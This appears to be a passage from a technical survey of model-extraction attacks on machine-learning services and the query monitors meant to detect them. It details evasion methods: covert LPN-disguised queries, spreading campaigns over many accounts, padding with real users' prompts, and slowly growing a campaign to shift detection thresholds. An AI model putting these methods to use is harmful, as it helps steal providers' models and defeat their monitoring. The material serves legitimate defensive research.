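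The kind of harmless queries used to hide an attack matters as much as their number. Against VarDetect and FDINet, the attacker needs real images from the target model's own field, which are easy to find for everyday objects but hard to find for skin lesions. If the attacker has plenty of these images, sending them alone may be more efficient than hiding an attack among them. Only Mei and colleagues measured the accuracy of the resulting copy when testing dilution.

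In nearly every case, the people who built the monitor also designed the adaptive attack. Yao and colleagues tested PRADA and SEAT independently, but only with known attacks. Knowing the system helps developers design attacks, but they have little reason to keep searching once one has failed. Pal and colleagues stopped after one optimisation method, and Mei and colleagues limited the attacker to a small share of suitable images. By contrast, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, independent researchers Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) adapted existing attacks to several similar monitors built to stop adversarial examples, and raised the success rate from almost zero to nearly 100% in some cases.

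## What can be proved about detection from queries alone

A failed simulated attack shows only that the monitor stopped one attacker using one method. A proof can cover every attacker, or show that no monitor of a given type can work. Cryptographers have proved results about query monitors for simple models such as decision trees, assuming that a certain problem takes computers too long to solve. Separate statistical results apply to any model without such an assumption, but their implications for a provider depend on how its honest customers behave.

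### Observational defences

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) covers monitors like PRADA with one abstract definition, that of an observational defence, which tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence can have two properties.

- **Completeness:** benign clients can use the model freely.
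- **Soundness:** the defence catches clients who are trying to copy the model and stops them before they succeed.

A monitor that never raises an alarm is complete, and one that blocks everybody is sound, so a useful defence needs both.

The argument that such a defence could give provable security starts from the advantage an attacker gains by choosing the queries. *Lecture 19* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), from an MIT course, illustrates this advantage with points on a circle that a straight line through the centre divides into two classes. An attacker who queries random points needs a few thousand to locate the line to within a thousandth of a radian, because some of them have to land very close to it. Choosing each point to halve the remaining range reduces the number to about a dozen.

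A monitor could remove this advantage by stopping every client whose queries don't look like random draws from ordinary traffic. Anyone who still copied the model would effectively have learned it from random labelled examples, which theorists call PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. If no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn a typical model of that type, no efficient attacker can make a working copy without being stopped. Honest customers aren't affected, because their queries do come from ordinary traffic.

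This argument needs a model that is hard to learn from ordinary examples. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, proved that decision trees are hard to learn in this sense, assuming that learning with errors (LWE), a problem used in lattice cryptography, takes long enough to solve. The proof rules out an efficient algorithm that works for every distribution of inputs, but a provider's customers may supply an easy distribution. The hardness is also mild, since a known algorithm learns a tree with up to N leaves over N yes-or-no features in N^O(log N) steps, or about 10^13 steps for 100 features if the constant in the exponent is 1.

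The assumption is doubtful for commercial neural networks. Their owners usually trained them on ordinary examples, and the Knockoff Nets attack copies classifiers by sending natural photographs unchanged. If ordinary queries are enough to copy a model, forcing attackers to send them may make copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

### The impossibility theorem

Karchmer's main theorem covers models that can be computed by a decision tree of polynomial size, a case where the security argument looks more promising. Polynomial size means that the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input features. If an assumption about the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem holds, no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound while also satisfying a basic form of completeness.

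The attacks in the proof work against every efficient observational defence of this type. The attacker doesn't adjust the queries along the way and needs no knowledge of the monitor, whereas the simulated attackers used to test PRADA, VarDetect and FDINet needed to know the algorithm or the threshold they were evading.

Canetti and Karchmer (2021) originally developed the technique behind these attacks in *Covert Learning* for a different problem. They imagine a biologist, Alice, who wants to learn which molecules bind to a protein but works in a laboratory where anyone can watch her experiments. She needs experiments that only she can learn from.

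The definition has two parts. The learner must end up with a good model, and a program that has only random labelled examples must be able to fake everything the observer sees, well enough that no efficient test can tell the fake from the real record. Watching the learner therefore gives an observer nothing more than a set of random examples would. This protects the learner only if a good model can be learned from chosen queries but not from random examples.

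Canetti and Karchmer noted that a query monitor is in the same position as Alice's observer, and wrote that this "raises concerns about the efficacy of query monitor defenses". If a monitor accepts honest clients who send random inputs, it must also accept a covert learner, because a monitor that could tell them apart would efficiently break LPN.

### How a query can look random and still inform the sender

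The simplest example uses a parity function, which takes a string of bits and returns 1 if the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the strings have six bits and the secret positions are the second and the fourth. An attacker could find out whether the fourth position is secret by sending 000100, but a string with a single 1 is conspicuous. Ozer and Yun describe another method, in which the attacker sends a random string and then the same string with one bit flipped. The two answers differ exactly when the flipped position is secret. A monitor could look for such pairs, much as PRADA detects digit images that an attacker has altered by a fixed step.

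Canetti and Karchmer hide the question inside a sum of earlier random queries. In this small example, the queries are added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0.

| Query | How the attacker made it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 101100 | at random | 1 |
| 001011 | at random | 0 |
| 110001 | at random | 1 |
| 011001 | 000100 plus the first and third queries | 1 |

Adding queries modulo 2 also adds their answers modulo 2. The first, third and fourth queries add up to 000100, and their answers add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the attacker knows that 000100 would have returned 1. The fourth position is therefore one of the secret positions. All four queries look random to an observer.

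An observer could still detect this disguise by guessing the hidden question and solving linear equations to check whether some combination of earlier queries explains the new one. The attacker therefore also flips a few bits of each disguised query at random. This introduces errors into the observer's equations, so finding the right combination becomes a learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. The flips sometimes spoil the attacker's own result, but if they are rare enough, the attacker can recover the answer by asking the same question several times under different disguises.

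With decision trees, the attacker can no longer decode each answer separately, so it pools all the answers and looks for parities that agree with the tree noticeably more often than chance. The random flips shrink this advantage over chance by a constant factor for every position in the parity, so the method finds only parities over on the order of log n positions for n-bit inputs. A weighted vote among these parities is enough to approximate any tree of polynomial size.

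### The distance to neural networks

Covert queries of this type look like uniformly random inputs, so the completeness condition has to cover clients who send such inputs. That may be reasonable for a model whose input is a list of unrelated yes-or-no features. A uniformly random image, however, is visual noise. PRADA accepts such images, but the provider of an image classifier could refuse them without losing many customers.

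Karchmer extended the technique to inputs whose features are independent but have different probabilities. The extension works only for functions that depend on at most on the order of log n features. Pixels in a photograph and words in a sentence are far from independent, and neither paper constructs covert queries that resemble photographs or sentences.

The accuracy guarantee for decision trees also assumes uniformly random inputs. A copy that agrees with the target on those can still fail on real images, as the Tramèr copy of a digit classifier did. The theorem shows that the number of queries grows polynomially, but it doesn't give a figure that a provider could compare with a daily quota.

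Neural networks include models at both extremes. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, Ozer and Yun describe an attack that queries along a straight line and looks for kinks in the output. Each kink shows where one unit switches on or off, and the change in slope there reveals that unit's weights. Under some conditions on the weights, this recovers the whole network efficiently. A deeper network can contain a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. No efficient attacker can copy such a network, even without a monitor. Commercial networks probably lie between these cases.

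Karchmer's theorem is a good reason to distrust general claims that a query monitor provably prevents extraction, but it is not evidence that a particular monitor for an image classifier or a chatbot will fail.

### Whether the assumption still stands in 2026

The LPN problem is to recover a secret string of n bits from many random strings and their parities with the secret, when some of the parities are wrong. Without the errors, routine linear algebra would recover the secret. With them, the obvious method is to try all 2^n secrets. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) recounts that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found an algorithm that needs 2^O(n/log n) samples and comparable time. In April 2026, Ozer and Yun still listed it as the fastest.

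Karchmer's theorem uses a stronger, "subexponential" version of the LPN assumption, which is roughly that solving LPN takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c between 0 and 1. The Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm doesn't contradict this, because the exponent in its running time is on the order of n/log n, which grows faster than n^c for every such c.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has a similar name but concerns a different problem, 3-SAT. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that this takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above 0. The new algorithm takes about 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The same post says the algorithm gives nothing new for problems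 such as Subset Sum, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The same obstacle applies to LPN. Each parity involves about n/2 bits, and breaking it into conditions on three variables adds about n/2 new variables. With 500 secret bits and 500 equations, the 3-SAT version would have about 125,000 variables, and solving it this way would take far longer than trying every possible secret. Even with a compact translation, a running time like the new one for 3-SAT would still be longer than 2^(n^c), and so compatible with the subexponential assumption.

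Lattice cryptography also faced new challenges in the autumn. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, discusses an algorithm from Anthropic that could in theory solve some of the problems meant to withstand quantum computers. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, an exploratory note written mostly by ChatGPT, tries to extend the 3-SAT method to some versions of LWE, under unproved hypotheses and without a practical attack. LPN is closely related to LWE, and *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes it as both the binary analogue of LWE and the problem of decoding a random linear code. But neither of the first two results is an algorithm for LPN.

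In early December 2026, the assumption was therefore still an unproved conjecture that nobody had broken. Its foundations are weaker than those of LWE, for which cryptographers have shown that solving typical instances would also solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call the corresponding question for LPN a central open one and give a partial answer. A fast algorithm for LPN would remove the basis for Karchmer's theorem, but it would not make any monitor secure.

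### The benign-coordination barrier

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, starts from a more practical problem. An attacker spreads a campaign over many accounts, each of which sends no more queries than an ordinary user. Nothing in the network or payment data links the accounts, so the provider has only the queries to work with. The mathematical results use standard statistical arguments, as Khilar acknowledges, and they apply to any target model.

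A monitor that looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar queries will always find some, because honest users coordinate too. Students in the same course ask about the same assignment, and a company runs one script from several accounts. Khilar calls the resulting limit on detection the benign-coordination barrier. Suppose the monitor scores every group and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. The barrier is then the score that the highest-scoring benign group exceeds in only a share α of weeks. The monitor detects a model-stealing campaign exactly when the campaign's score is above the barrier.

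Khilar concedes that, for a monitor that works this way, the barrier is little more than another name for the detection threshold. The definition is still useful because it involves only benign traffic, so a provider can measure the barrier before any attack. The barrier also varies between services, so a campaign that one would catch easily could go undetected at another where honest customers coordinate more.

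If benign groups have independent scores, the barrier should rise with the number of customers. With 20 benign groups in an average week and a 1% false-alarm rate, a campaign would have to outrank all but one in 2,000 benign groups. With 200 groups a week, that would become all but one in 20,000. Khilar's data contradicted this prediction for one of the main detectors, whose threshold stayed flat as the population grew.

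### When a benign group behaves identically

Suppose that in some weeks a benign group behaves exactly as the campaign would. Khilar's law-matching result limits how often any monitor can catch such a campaign:

detection rate ≤ α / π

where π is the probability that the benign group appears in a given week.

A numerical example illustrates the proof. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 1,000 weeks without a campaign, it raises an alarm in about 10. If the matching group appears in 100 of those weeks, then even if all 10 alarms fall in the group's weeks, the monitor raises an alarm in only 10% of them. Because a week with the campaign looks the same as a week with the group, the monitor catches the campaign at most 10% of the time.

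| Weeks in which the matching group appears | Highest possible detection rate at α = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1% or fewer | no limit |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| every week | 1% |

In the last row, the monitor is no better than a random alarm. Neither unlimited computing power nor a better embedding would help, because nothing in the queries distinguishes an attacker from a benign user. In this respect the result is stronger than Karchmer's, which does not rule out that a monitor with unlimited computing power could recognise a covert learner.

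"Exactly" is a demanding condition, though, because it covers the joint distribution of everything the accounts send, including how their queries relate to each other, and the group must be independent of the rest of that week's traffic. A covert learner can generate suitable queries from scratch, but an attacker who wants to match real customers needs a supply of queries that are both useful for training and typical of those customers. A relay, which forwards real customers' requests to the target model, has such a supply, but the way it mixes their sessions within one account might still make its traffic differ from theirs.

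### How long detection takes

Most campaigns will not match a benign group exactly. If some difference remains and the campaign continues, evidence accumulates. Suppose the monitor's weekly score has distribution P₀ without a campaign and P₁ with one, and that scores in different weeks are independent. Abraham Wald's theory of sequential tests, from the 1940s, gives the average time that the best possible test needs:

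weeks to detection ≈ ln(1/α) / D(P₁‖P₀)

D is the relative entropy, or divergence. It is the average, when there is a campaign, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the observed score is with a campaign than without one. D therefore measures the evidence from a typical week. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For α = 1%, the test needs ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

A campaign that supplies 1 nat a week lasts about five weeks before the alarm, and one that supplies 0.1 nats a week lasts about 46. Halving the difference from benign traffic doubles the time. An attacker who imitates ordinary users therefore has more time before the alarm, and may never trigger it if the campaign finishes early enough.

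In this formula, α is the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per week is much less strict, because the risk accumulates.

Wald's test also requires the monitor to know both distributions. A real monitor doesn't know P₁, so it has to use another method, for example ranking each week's score among past benign scores. A rank gives limited evidence, however extreme the score. With 320 past windows, one week can add at most about 2.24 nats of evidence under Khilar's method, so even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to reach 4.6 nats.

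### How many extra useful queries an attacker can hide

Khilar applies the same reasoning to individual queries. Suppose the attacker wants to copy one skill, such as mathematics, and a share p of benign queries is useful for that purpose. The attacker needs a higher share, c. The campaign that is hardest to detect sends the same mathematical questions that real users send, in the same proportions, and the same other queries too, and changes only the balance between the two groups. Each query then supplies on average

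d(c‖p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

nats of evidence. If c is only slightly above p, this is approximately (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Keeping the total below ln(1/α) over n queries gives the largest number of extra useful queries:

extra ≈ √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

This is a square-root law like those in steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking data. The number of useful queries in benign traffic varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). At α = 1%, the attacker can add about three standard deviations' worth of useful queries under the formula.

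In the traffic Khilar studied, WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, 1.48% of benign queries were useful in this sense. Suppose the attacker's accounts send 1,640 queries a week between them. Over twelve weeks this makes 19,680 queries, of which 1.48%, or 291, would be useful if the accounts behaved like everyone else. The number of extra ones is

√(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.61) ≈ 51

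The attacker gets about 342 useful queries, and their share rises only from 1.48% to 1.74%. Running the campaign four times as long would double the number of extra useful queries to about 103.

A greedier attacker might make half the queries useful. The divergence is then

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.0148) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9852) ≈ 1.42 nats per query

and 4.61/1.42 is about 3.2, so a test that knew which accounts to watch would need only three or four queries. Each useful query adds 3.52 nats and each of the others subtracts 0.68, so the second useful query would usually be enough.

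The square-root law limits the extra useful queries an attacker can send, but not the 1.48% of queries that are useful under ordinary behaviour. An attacker who keeps to that share can collect 10,000 useful queries by sending about 676,000 in total, spread over enough accounts to keep each one's volume normal. Staying hidden this way takes about 68 queries for each useful one, and the theory does not establish whether that is practical for the attacker.

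### What the ideal test knows and a real monitor does not

Both calculations assume that whoever runs the test knows which accounts belong to the attacker, which queries the attacker considers useful, and exactly how often benign users send such queries. A provider with 100,000 accounts knows none of this for certain. It can't flag every account in which half the queries are about mathematics, because that would also flag mathematics teachers.

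Khilar works out a version in which the monitor knows what type of user each account resembles but not which accounts collude. If a share q of the A benign accounts specialises in the task and each of the attacker's accounts poses as one of these, the number that can hide for w weeks is about

√(2Aq ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q)))

In the WildChat data, q was 0.25%, so 100,000 accounts would include roughly 250 genuine specialists. Over twelve weeks, about 14 of the attacker's accounts can hide among them. If each sent 33 queries a week, they would collect around 5,500 answers to queries the attacker chose, compared with 342 useful answers when the monitor knew the accounts.

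Even this is probably optimistic for the defender. The formula assumes that the number of specialists is drawn at random each week, but the same teachers come back every Monday, so twelve weeks of records contain less information than twelve independent draws. The true share also changes over time. In the first example, the attacker's whole excess raises the share by 0.26 percentage points, and the start of a school term could easily raise it more. A monitor that cannot distinguish such a rise from an attack has to tolerate more than 51 extra queries.

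The formulas are theorems, or standard approximations to theorems, and hold for any service that meets their assumptions, but the values of π, p and q describe one service's customers. The next table shows the results of Khilar's formulas for other values of p, again with 19,680 queries and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Share of benign queries that are useful | Useful queries expected | Extra useful queries | Queries needed to detect accounts with half useful |
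|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48% | 291 | 51 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 984 | 93 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 3,936 | 170 | 21 |

A general chatbot might be near the top of the table for mathematics, while a tutoring service would be near the bottom or beyond it. An attacker using the tutoring service could collect thousands of useful answers in twelve weeks without differing at all from its other customers.

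## Experiments on language-model traffic

Monitors built for image classifiers don't work directly on a service that answers in text. The nearest text equivalent of PRADA's pixel distance is a letter-by-letter distance, which would be almost useless because two questions can mean the same thing and share almost no words. Text monitors instead compare embeddings, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that a sentence encoder produces for each query. The encoder is a small language model separate from the target, and it gives similar numbers to queries about similar things.

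PRADA, HODA, FDINet and ADD all depend on the class that the target assigns to a query, but a chatbot may not assign classes. A general chatbot is also trained on a large part of the public web, so there is no compact training set to compare queries with. The newer monitors instead use the provider's record of past queries to define ordinary use.

Ordinary queries to a language model are much more varied than those to a classifier for, for example, road signs, whose customers send images of road signs. Chatbot users send homework, contracts, poems and broken code, and the mixture changes from week to week.

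### PRADA and SEAT on text

Liu and colleagues ran PRADA and SEAT on embedded text queries, keeping the original decision rules as far as possible. Neither method could tell attackers from benign clients. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign clients and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%. PRADA relies on the distances between a benign client's queries following a normal distribution, and distances between embedded sentences evidently often don't. SEAT looks for many pairs of similar queries, which an attacker who sends different questions need not produce.

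Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, measured how much PRADA reduces a copy's agreement with its target. Their simulated attacker trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 500 queries. On a set of medical exam questions, the copy agreed with the target 62.3% of the time without a defence and 61.8% with PRADA, a difference well within the variation between runs. Averaged over five medical, financial and legal benchmarks, agreement fell from 44.0% to 43.6%. They attribute the small effect to PRADA's response as well as its detection, because the attacker could still collect enough useful answers after an alarm limited its query rate.

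Their own defence scores each session by whether a query is at least eight tokens (word pieces) long, whether it contains words such as "define" or "explain", and how many queries the session has already contained. Once the score passes 0.6, the service adds a sentence to each answer that mentions a real but useless topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. The sentence is intended to draw the attacker's next queries to that topic. In the medical test, this lowered the copy's agreement by 8.2 percentage points, but by only 1.1 points when the attacker split the 500 queries over 20 sessions.

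None of 8,242 benign questions triggered the defence, but Dai and Dong scored each question separately, and the score rises with session length. With their settings for a 500-query attack, any client who sends 179 queries of eight tokens or more in one session scores above 0.6, even with no suspicious words. In a separate check on heavy legitimate users, the 95th percentile score was at most 0.57, so sessions that long may be rare. The formula also divides session length by the attacker's total query budget, which a real provider would not know.

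### Comparing windows of traffic with benign history

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that tests whether a window of 1,500 queries as a whole differs from past benign traffic, rather than judging each query individually. The window can come from one account or many. Like VarDetect, the monitor uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the distance between two sets of embeddings.

1. The provider embeds a history of benign queries and keeps 80% of it as a reference.
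2. It draws 1,000 pairs of benign batches from the reference, computes the squared MMD of each pair, and sets the detection threshold at the 95th percentile of the results.
3. For each new window, the monitor computes the squared MMD between the window and 20 benign batches, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

This needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested it on fourteen pairs of attack and benign queries, and adapted older detectors to the same embeddings and windows. The table shows the share of windows flagged for some of them. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of benign traffic, taking its spread into account.

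| Detector | Benign only | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

PRADA does better here than under its original rules, partly because the adapted version also raises an alarm when distances are unusually regular, a change that added 30.4 percentage points to its average detection rate. Its detection rate on pure attacks averaged 77.8% but varied widely. When the attacker sent Wikipedia text chosen for the task, PRADA caught every attack window aimed at a classifier of long film reviews and none aimed at a classifier of short ones, although it caught every window of two other attacks on short reviews.

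A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of benign windows, but MMD flagged only 0.3% because of the averaging in step 3. The threshold comes from single comparisons, and an average over 20 batches varies less than these do, so it rarely reaches the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used one batch instead of 20, false positives rose to 5.3%.

Detection of thinly spread attacks depended heavily on what the attacker and the honest customers were sending.

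| Attack queries | Benign queries | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions in a fixed template | The same kind of questions, no template | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text chosen for the task | Long film reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Random words | Yes-or-no questions | 91% | 100% |
| Medical questions | Medical questions from real chatbot users | 47% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text chosen for the task | News articles | 28% | 99% |
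| Wikipedia sentences | Reading questions | 4% | 61% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Yes-or-no questions | 4% | 51% |

Strings of random words are easy to spot, but ordinary encyclopaedia sentences are hard to pick out among ordinary questions. The medical pair is the closest to a real chatbot, and its 47% result was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three random splits of the data.

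In a test on five of the pairs, enlarging the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised detection of attacks that made up 5% of traffic from 1.2% to 74.4%. The squared MMD is proportional to the square of the attack's share, while its chance variation is inversely proportional to the window's size, so halving the share requires a window about four times as large for the same detection rate. By this rule, reaching 74.4% would take windows of about 37,500 queries for an attack that makes up 1% of traffic, and about 15 million for one that makes up 0.05%. Over 15 million queries, ordinary changes in what people ask would probably affect the result more than the attack would.

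The false-positive rate would probably be higher in a real service. In thirteen of the fourteen pairs, the "ordinary customer" sends queries from one benchmark dataset, such as film reviews or reading questions, and both the history and the test windows are random samples from it. The benign traffic therefore doesn't change over time, and every benign client resembles every other. The fourteen pairs also contain only ten separate tests of benign traffic, because eight of the attacks share four benign datasets.

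### Attackers who choose queries to match, and history that contains attacks

For the adaptive test, Liu and colleagues chose an attack on a classifier that labels short film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker picks useful queries from Wikipedia text. One variant also penalised queries that raise the MMD, and the other favoured queries close to benign ones.

| Attack | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% or more | Copy's accuracy | Copy's agreement with target |
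|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| MMD penalty | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Close to benign queries | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The attackers gained little, and their copy lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, which would be right about half the time on this task. But they could only choose different queries from Wikipedia text. An attacker who sent public film reviews, which are easy to find, would match the benign traffic much better and might also train a better copy. Liu and colleagues mention paraphrasing and larger pools of candidate queries as stronger attacks that they did not try.

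The benign history may also contain attack queries that nobody noticed. Liu and colleagues mixed some into the reference on purpose.

| Attack share of the history | Benign windows flagged | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% | Pure attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

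The monitor is least likely to flag windows whose attack share matches that of the history, because those windows now look normal. With 10% contamination, both clean traffic and traffic with half the history's share of attack queries look abnormal. A provider would notice if its monitor suddenly flagged most honest windows. Contamination of 1% is harder to notice because it doesn't change the false-positive rate, but it halves the detection rate for windows with a 5% attack share.

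### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar's monitor is designed for the campaigns that the benign-coordination barrier describes, which are spread over many accounts. It looks for groups of accounts instead of testing a whole window of traffic. The tests use the WildChat log and treat each anonymised internet address as an account. Fifty of the accounts in a week act as colluders, each sending about as many queries as a typical user, for a total of around 1,640 a week.

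1. It gives each account a fingerprint of the topics it asks about. For each of 300 random directions ω, it adds up exp(−iω·φ(x)) over the account's queries x, where φ(x) is the embedding. Each term is an arrow of length 1. Arrows from similar queries point the same way and add up to a long one, while arrows from unrelated queries mostly cancel.
2. It subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of ordinary queries from the previous four weeks would give, and rescales the result. What remains is the account's deviation from normal traffic.
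3. It compares the deviations of all pairs of accounts and picks out the group that contributes most to the overall pattern.
4. It scores the group. The score is high if the group concentrates on a broad topic without sending many near-duplicates.
5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores from past weeks.

Khilar calls this basic version the two-scale test. Its weak point is step 3, because a single user with a strong interest can outweigh a whole campaign. Suppose a student who asks only about chemistry deviates from normal traffic by 8 units, and three colluding accounts each deviate by 4 units towards mathematics. In a matrix of pairwise products, the student contributes 8² = 64 and the colluders contribute 3 × 4² = 48, so the monitor picks the student. If the colluders replace half their queries with ordinary ones, each colluder's deviation shrinks to 2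 and their total contribution drops to 12.

"Hollowed selection" fixes this by setting each account's product with itself to 0 and rescaling every deviation to length 1, so that only its direction counts. The student, who has no partner, now contributes 0. The three colluders contribute 2, the largest eigenvalue of the new matrix, whether their deviations originally had length 4 or 2. The protection is only partial, because real padding also blurs the direction. A third version, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 groups a week and keeps the highest score.

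### Results on weeks that Khilar had not used

Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of the log, then ran it once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks. Test populations in those weeks had 64 to 252 accounts. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm when the campaign was present and raised none on the same accounts without it.

| Traffic added to the week | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
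|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Undisguised campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Padded campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest team running a mathematics benchmark from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| The same from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The undisguised campaign sends problems from MetaMathQA, a public collection of machine-generated mathematics questions. The padded campaign mixes these problems with an equal number of real users' prompts. The least detectable campaign uses only real users' prompts, half of them mathematical.

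Only hollowed selection still caught padded campaigns. It caught between 50% and 57% for three random versions of the campaign, 89% with a different sentence encoder, and 96% on full weekly populations of 260 to 469 accounts. The frozen test showed that results from the development weeks had overstated the performance of the other two methods. In those weeks, the two-scale test had caught 21% of padded campaigns and multi-outlier selection around 40%.

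By comparison, monitors that analyzed each account separately caught at most 1% of the undisguised campaigns on the development weeks. Attackers can evade these monitors by spreading queries over accounts, as the image experiments suggested.

The two-scale test's success against undisguised campaigns depended on what they sent. On the development weeks, it caught campaigns of generated mathematics problems in 93% of weeks and campaigns of programming tasks in 62%. It caught only 1% of those that sent Alpaca, a general collection of instructions on many subjects. An attacker who wants to copy a chatbot's general behaviour may send such a mixture, and would then not need padding.

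When the two-scale test raised an alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of all colluders. When attackers reordered the same mathematics problems to keep the score low, the test's detection rate fell from 80% to 31%, even without padding.

### What each campaign was worth to the attacker

Khilar trained a small student model with 360 million parameters on the data each campaign would have collected, then tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The student solved 3.5% of the problems before training. The table gives its improvement after 3,000 queries.

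| Campaign | Improvement | Share of the undisguised campaign's |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 10.4 points | 100% |
| Padded | 7.6 points | 73% |
| Problems rewritten in the style of real users | 4.4 points | 42% |
| Least detectable | 2.2 points | 21% |

No monitor detected either of the last two campaigns at a useful rate. Another small model rewrote the problems, and it imitated users badly. A classifier could nearly always tell its messages from real ones. After Khilar reweighted the rewrites to match real prompts, they were equivalent to only about 151 distinct examples. An attacker with a better writing model could probably keep more than 42%.

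The comparison may also exaggerate how much accuracy an attacker loses by staying hidden. The student learned from the dataset's own worked solutions in the undisguised campaign, but from the chatbot's 2023 and 2024 replies when trained on real users' prompts, so some of the difference may come from the answers rather than the questions. The difference is also small, at 2.2 points, or about nine problems out of 400, averaged over two training runs.

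Padding hinders the attacker when the student model lacks the skill, but has almost no effect when the student only needs a few examples of how to show it. A somewhat larger and better model that already had the skill improved by 9.8 points after just 100 mathematics prompts and by no more than that after 900, whether or not half the prompts were padding. It was apparently learning the answer format.

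Even an undisguised campaign can improve the student model before the alarm. At 1,640 queries a week, all three detectors typically raised their first alarm at the end of the first week. By then the small student had improved by 8.8 points, compared with the 15.9 points it would have gained after 10,000 queries. PRADA had the same problem on digit classifiers, because the attacker gets much of the benefit from the first answers.

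### Three ways the monitor fails

#### A campaign that grows slowly

Every threshold is based on past weeks, so an attacker can change what counts as normal by starting with a small campaign and gradually expanding it. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily over eight weeks before reaching full size. On the 17 later weeks, detection of the full-size campaign fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, from 89% to 0% for multi-outlier selection, and from 80% to 2% for the two-scale test.

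A long history does not protect against this. The threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so the highest 1% determine it. Khilar scored 40 samples of accounts per week, so the 31 weeks of history before the test contain 1,240 scores. Thirteen high scores can move the threshold, and a single contaminated week can produce that many. Contamination of 1% did much less damage in the test by Liu and colleagues, but the stray queries in that test affected only the reference and its ordinary variation instead of directly setting the alarm level, as they do here.

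Keeping a frozen copy of the reference helps a little. On the development weeks, a slow start had reduced the two-scale test's detection rate from 95% to 12%, and the frozen copy raised it to 44%, with 5.2% false alarms. The copy goes out of date as users' interests change, so the provider must choose between a reference that attackers can influence and one that no longer describes its customers.

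#### Honest benchmarking

The monitor flags a team that uses ten accounts to test the model on mathematics problems about as often as it flags the undisguised campaign. Tuning would not fix this, because the two-scale test responds to any group whose shared topic is unusual in the week's traffic. Khilar designed the test to recognise machine-generated datasets, which cover a topic without repeating themselves, but found that it caught human-written problems more often (94% of weeks) than generated ones (79%).

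Companies and researchers regularly compare chatbots on standard problem sets, so these alarms would be routine. Benchmarks that cover many subjects cause fewer alarms. A broad academic test set triggered the two-scale test in 2% to 7% of weeks, presumably for the same reason that the test missed the Alpaca campaign. A provider could clear most honest teams by asking them what they are doing, but only if a person reviews the alarm before the provider suspends an account.

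#### Realistic numbers of colluders

Colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of each population in the main tests, but 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would make up only 0.05%. To get closer to that share, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into larger populations and kept the campaign the same. The table gives detection rates at thresholds chosen in hindsight to produce 1% false alarms. A provider could not choose thresholds this way.

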